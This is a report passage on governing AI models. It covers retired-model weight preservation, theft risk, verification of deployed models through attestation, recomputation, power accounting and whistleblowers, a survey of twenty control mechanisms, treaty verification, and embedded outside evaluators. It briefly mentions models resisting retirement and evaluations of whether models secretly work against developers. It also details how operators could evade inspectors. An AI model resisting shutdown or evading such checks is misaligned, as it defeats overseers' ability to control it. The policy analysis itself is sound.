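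Preserving the weights helps researchers, but it helps users only if Anthropic makes the model available again. Recreating the product those users knew would also require the old runtime package and their saved notes. The safety argument is plausible, since a model that expects to return has less reason to resist retirement, but the announcement gives no evidence that the promise changes how models behave.

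Anthropic later went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its app, and to programmers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, after the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic doesn't promise this for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

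The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but objects that it would end if Anthropic shut down. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights then. That would protect the models if Anthropic went bankrupt, but the new custodian would need security as good as Anthropic's, and every transfer is another opportunity for theft.

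Anthropic calls preservation a small, low-cost step. That is true of storage, since 20 models of 1.05 terabytes each, with one backup, would need only 42 terabytes. The announcement doesn't mention the cost of security. If each of those 40 copies were in a different place, and each place had a 0.1% chance of a theft every year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

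Keeping all the copies in two vaults with the same annual risk would reduce this to about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰), but a thief who broke into either vault would get all 20 models. The average number of copies stolen would be 0.4 in both cases. Moving the copies into vaults therefore helps only if the vaults are safer than ordinary storage.

A developer can keep a retired model's weights offline because nobody needs daily access to them. It can encrypt the files and divide the key among several people, so that no one can open them alone. Theft also becomes less dangerous as a model ages if newer open-weight models can do the same things. Opus 3, a model from March 2024, probably poses little risk, even though Anthropic still has to keep its weights on working servers. The case for offline storage is much stronger for Mythos 5, whose weights could still help someone write attack code after Anthropic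 retires it.

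## Can outsiders check what is reported?

A developer that says it keeps a retired model's weights in one vault is asking people to trust that no other copies exist. An auditor, regulator or rival government might want to confirm that the model answering requests is the one the developer named, that it runs where the developer says, and that nobody is running undeclared copies elsewhere.

The hardest thing to check is whether undeclared copies exist. An inspector checking which model is running, or where, can start with a particular machine, but ruling out other copies means considering every machine in the world that could hold one. The 1.05-terabyte model fits on an ordinary disk and runs on 16 chips, or two servers, so testing the declared servers can't rule out a copy running on two others.

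*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the problem in a similar way. A state would have to show that its declared computing work was as described and that it did no undeclared large-scale work, in known data centres or hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing a swapped model at a declared site but a 10% chance of finding a hidden site, the state would use a hidden site and have a 10% chance of being caught.

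### Evidence from the machines

The easiest check is to ask the model questions and see whether it behaves like the one the developer named. But an operator might recognise the test questions, or the tester's internet address, and answer with a different model. Outsiders also can't run this check on systems that the public can't use.

Attestation gives better evidence. The regulator would keep the hash of the approved model and compare it with the hash in the hardware's signed statement. A match proves only what one chip was running at one time, so a dishonest operator could show the regulator its attested servers and run an unapproved successor on ordinary ones. A state might also steal the signing key or persuade a manufacturer to build in a back door.

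Hardware that can produce such an attestation is already on sale, but Ansari found that none of four large providers let customers of their model services obtain one. A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. Researchers have demonstrated this on small models, but for a frontier model it would cost orders of magnitude more than a commercial service could afford.

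Evidence of location is weaker still. Cloud companies keep records by region, but Ansari points out that these show where a request entered the system and where the provider sent it, not which chips processed it. A signed timing test from the chip would be more convincing.

Recomputing a sample of replies can help an outsider identify which model produced them, just as it can help a developer detect stolen weights. If the operator claims to have used model A but used model B, many of the recorded tokens won't match A's output. Inspectors could also repeat short stretches of a training run to check how the developer made a successor. They would need the weights and customers' prompts for these checks, so Baker and colleagues suggest running them on a small group of computers that both sides have secured.

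Recomputation can confirm the records that inspectors receive, but an operator can withhold others. It might also design false code and data that pass a partial rerun. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

### Accounting for chips and power

To find missing records, inspectors can estimate how much work a data centre could have done and subtract the work it declared. They can base the estimate on the number of chips and on power meters. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which use up to 700 watts each, or 7 megawatts in total. If the estimate could be wrong by 3%, the operator could hide the work of 300 chips:

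300 ÷ 16 = 18.75, or 18 complete replicas of the large model

At 50 sessions per replica, 18 replicas amount to 900 undeclared sessions. An operator could hide about ten times as many at a site ten times as large.

The operator could widen the gap by understating how efficiently its declared work used the chips. If it said that a job used 35% of the chips' theoretical speed when the true figure was 40%, the job would have taken only seven-eighths of the declared time (35 ÷ 40). The chips would be free for the other eighth, equivalent to having 1,250 of the 10,000 chips free all the time. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of the best efficiency each kind of job can reach, which Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop.

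Other equipment on the same power supply makes the estimate less accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes data centres that do nothing but AI work, and describes this as highly feasible within one to two years. That seems reasonable for new buildings, but separating the equipment would be more disruptive for cloud companies that already keep AI chips and ordinary servers together.

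### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with a register and check that nobody has tampered with the meters. A visit only shows what was in the building that day, so an operator with enough warning could move servers out beforehand. Inspectors also can't tell which model a chip is running by looking at it. Visits are much harder to arrange if the data centre is on a military base, where inspectors might see other secrets, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping data centres separate from military bases.

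People who work on a hidden project can report what no meter would show. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With five people, it is about 5%. Training a frontier model secretly would take a large staff, but a handful of loyal engineers could keep a few replicas running. Interviews also work less well with small groups, which can agree on a story more easily. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other side's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing its source.

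### Twenty mechanisms, and whom they would stop

Ansari's September 2026 survey covers twenty ways to govern a model while it is in use. Six monitor what the system does, seven are meant to verify the resulting records, and seven enforce limits. Its ratings draw on academic papers and on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including usage meters, regional restrictions and output filters, have a basis in commercial systems already in production. Two more, one of them attestation, could be ready in two to three years. Zero-knowledge proofs and signed certificates for every output need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari calls the last mechanism, measuring the energy and cost of individual requests, speculative.

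Ansari then rates each of the 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by their resources and role. The table shows how many mechanisms are adequate against people who use a model and against those who deploy it.

| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partial against a capable state that deploys the model. Most of them depend on the cooperation of the company that runs the service, but a state can run a model on its own servers without that company's meters or filters.

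The three measures rated partial are attestation, cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls, and limits on how many requests a customer may send. These ratings may be too high. Attestation is rated partial on the assumption that providers will soon offer it, and request limits constrain a state only if it still needs a commercial service. Ansari makes the same assumption about output certificates but rates them inadequate because no provider offers them.

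A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the others, where the second rater was stricter. Cohen's kappa measures how far such agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement was five of the seven mechanisms, or 0.714. Ansari reports an unweighted kappa of 0.53, which implies chance agreement of about 0.39. The better-known figure of 0.74 comes from a weighted version that treats one-step differences as minor. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement could have changed either kappa considerably, and Ansari warns against reading too much into them. The check covered only the readiness ratings, not the 240 ratings against adversaries that produced the finding about states.

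A high readiness rating doesn't mean an outsider can trust the result. Usage meters count as ready because providers bill by them, but a regulator would be reading the provider's own numbers. Reports of capability tests also count as ready, although a developer could skip a test or run it on a different model. The survey treats models on home computers as a gap in its coverage and doesn't rate them separately. Its ratings are judgments based on documents, not on attacks on working systems, so they don't rule out that a mechanism could be made adequate.

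### Could states verify a treaty?

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they consider what states could build as well as what companies already sell. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, they propose six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- taps that record the data passing between chips
- power meters and other sensors
- whistleblower programmes
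- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance alone, so using several protects against a failure in one. The last three could provide some assurance fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

The proposals deal differently with chips already in use. Baker and colleagues would add sensors and taps to existing machines, although the strongest taps need redesigned hardware and some insecure chips might need replacing. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely more on the supply chain. They would record who has held each chip since it left the factory, monitor key manufacturing materials and limit production, an approach they model on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. This would track new chips well,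 but a register started now would require reconstructing where existing chips had gone, and owners of smuggled chips would have a strong incentive not to help.

Small deployments are easier to hide than large ones. A secret site with 100,000 H100s would need up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They see some benefit in limiting government intrusion this way, but admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even at a smaller scale.

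Two of the layers might cover smaller deployments. Inspectors could in principle know about every use of a model if chips with suitable security features or taps held its weights encrypted, and only other monitored chips could decrypt them. Like model locking, this scheme would miss any unencrypted copy made before it began.

Governments also have reasons to refuse inspections. The files that inspectors need to identify are the ones a spy would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues propose letting both sides vet the monitoring devices and analysing the data without releasing it, but each government would still have to trust that the other hadn't hidden something in the hardware. Some of these devices could switch chips off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

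Sovereignty may be an even harder objection to overcome. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Ansari notes that a request can come from one country, go to a provider based in a second, and run on chips from a third in a building in a fourth, so it is unclear whose rules should apply. Checking individual requests also resembles surveillance of private communications, which many people would oppose even from their own government.

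A government might accept inspections in return for something it wants. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use American chips, it could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules. This could interest China, whose foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule on remote access, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Washington would need to trust the technical checks before lifting those bans, and the checks aren't ready.

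### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

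METR has fewer such ties and more access. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these redactions in public without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

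With this access, METR could check Anthropic's statements about a model's internal use against the company's systems and staff accounts. Such a check would be much better evidence than a public report, though it wouldn't reveal a copy that Anthropic's systems don't record.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

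| Evaluator | Subject of the first assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI says that evaluators may see saved versions of models, source code and training data when an assessment needs them. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but makes it harder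 to report a concern that only one employee was willing to describe.

Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, because evaluators cannot access OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also consider them a retreat. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, or how many copies of a model exist.

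OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed this voluntary accord in late September, committing to independent external auditors. An auditor can leave if a company withholds evidence, but a voluntary accord gives the auditor no power to compel the company to provide it. From 2028, Illinois law will require audits of the largest developers.

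Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind in which, according to the company's researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This makes it much harder for the developer to prepare for the test, but the auditor also needs evidence that the model it tested is the one customers use.

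### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government's announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions verification. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

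Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made using AI, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Even a written promise would be extremely hard for outsiders to check, because the same model can advise an officer or replace one, depending on the software around it.

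The incident channel could still be useful without inspections. If Chinese officials found an American model's stolen weights on a server in Shanghai, they could send Washington the files' hashes, and the developer could compare them with its records within minutes. A match would confirm that copy, but Washington would have to rely on China's word and its own intelligence to learn whether there were others.

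The two governments could begin with a joint trial of power meters and recomputation on an open-weight model in an ordinary data centre, where neither side would have to reveal a secret model. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots and trying to defeat the equipment before states depend on it. Even a joint trial would need political support while the two countries are in dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
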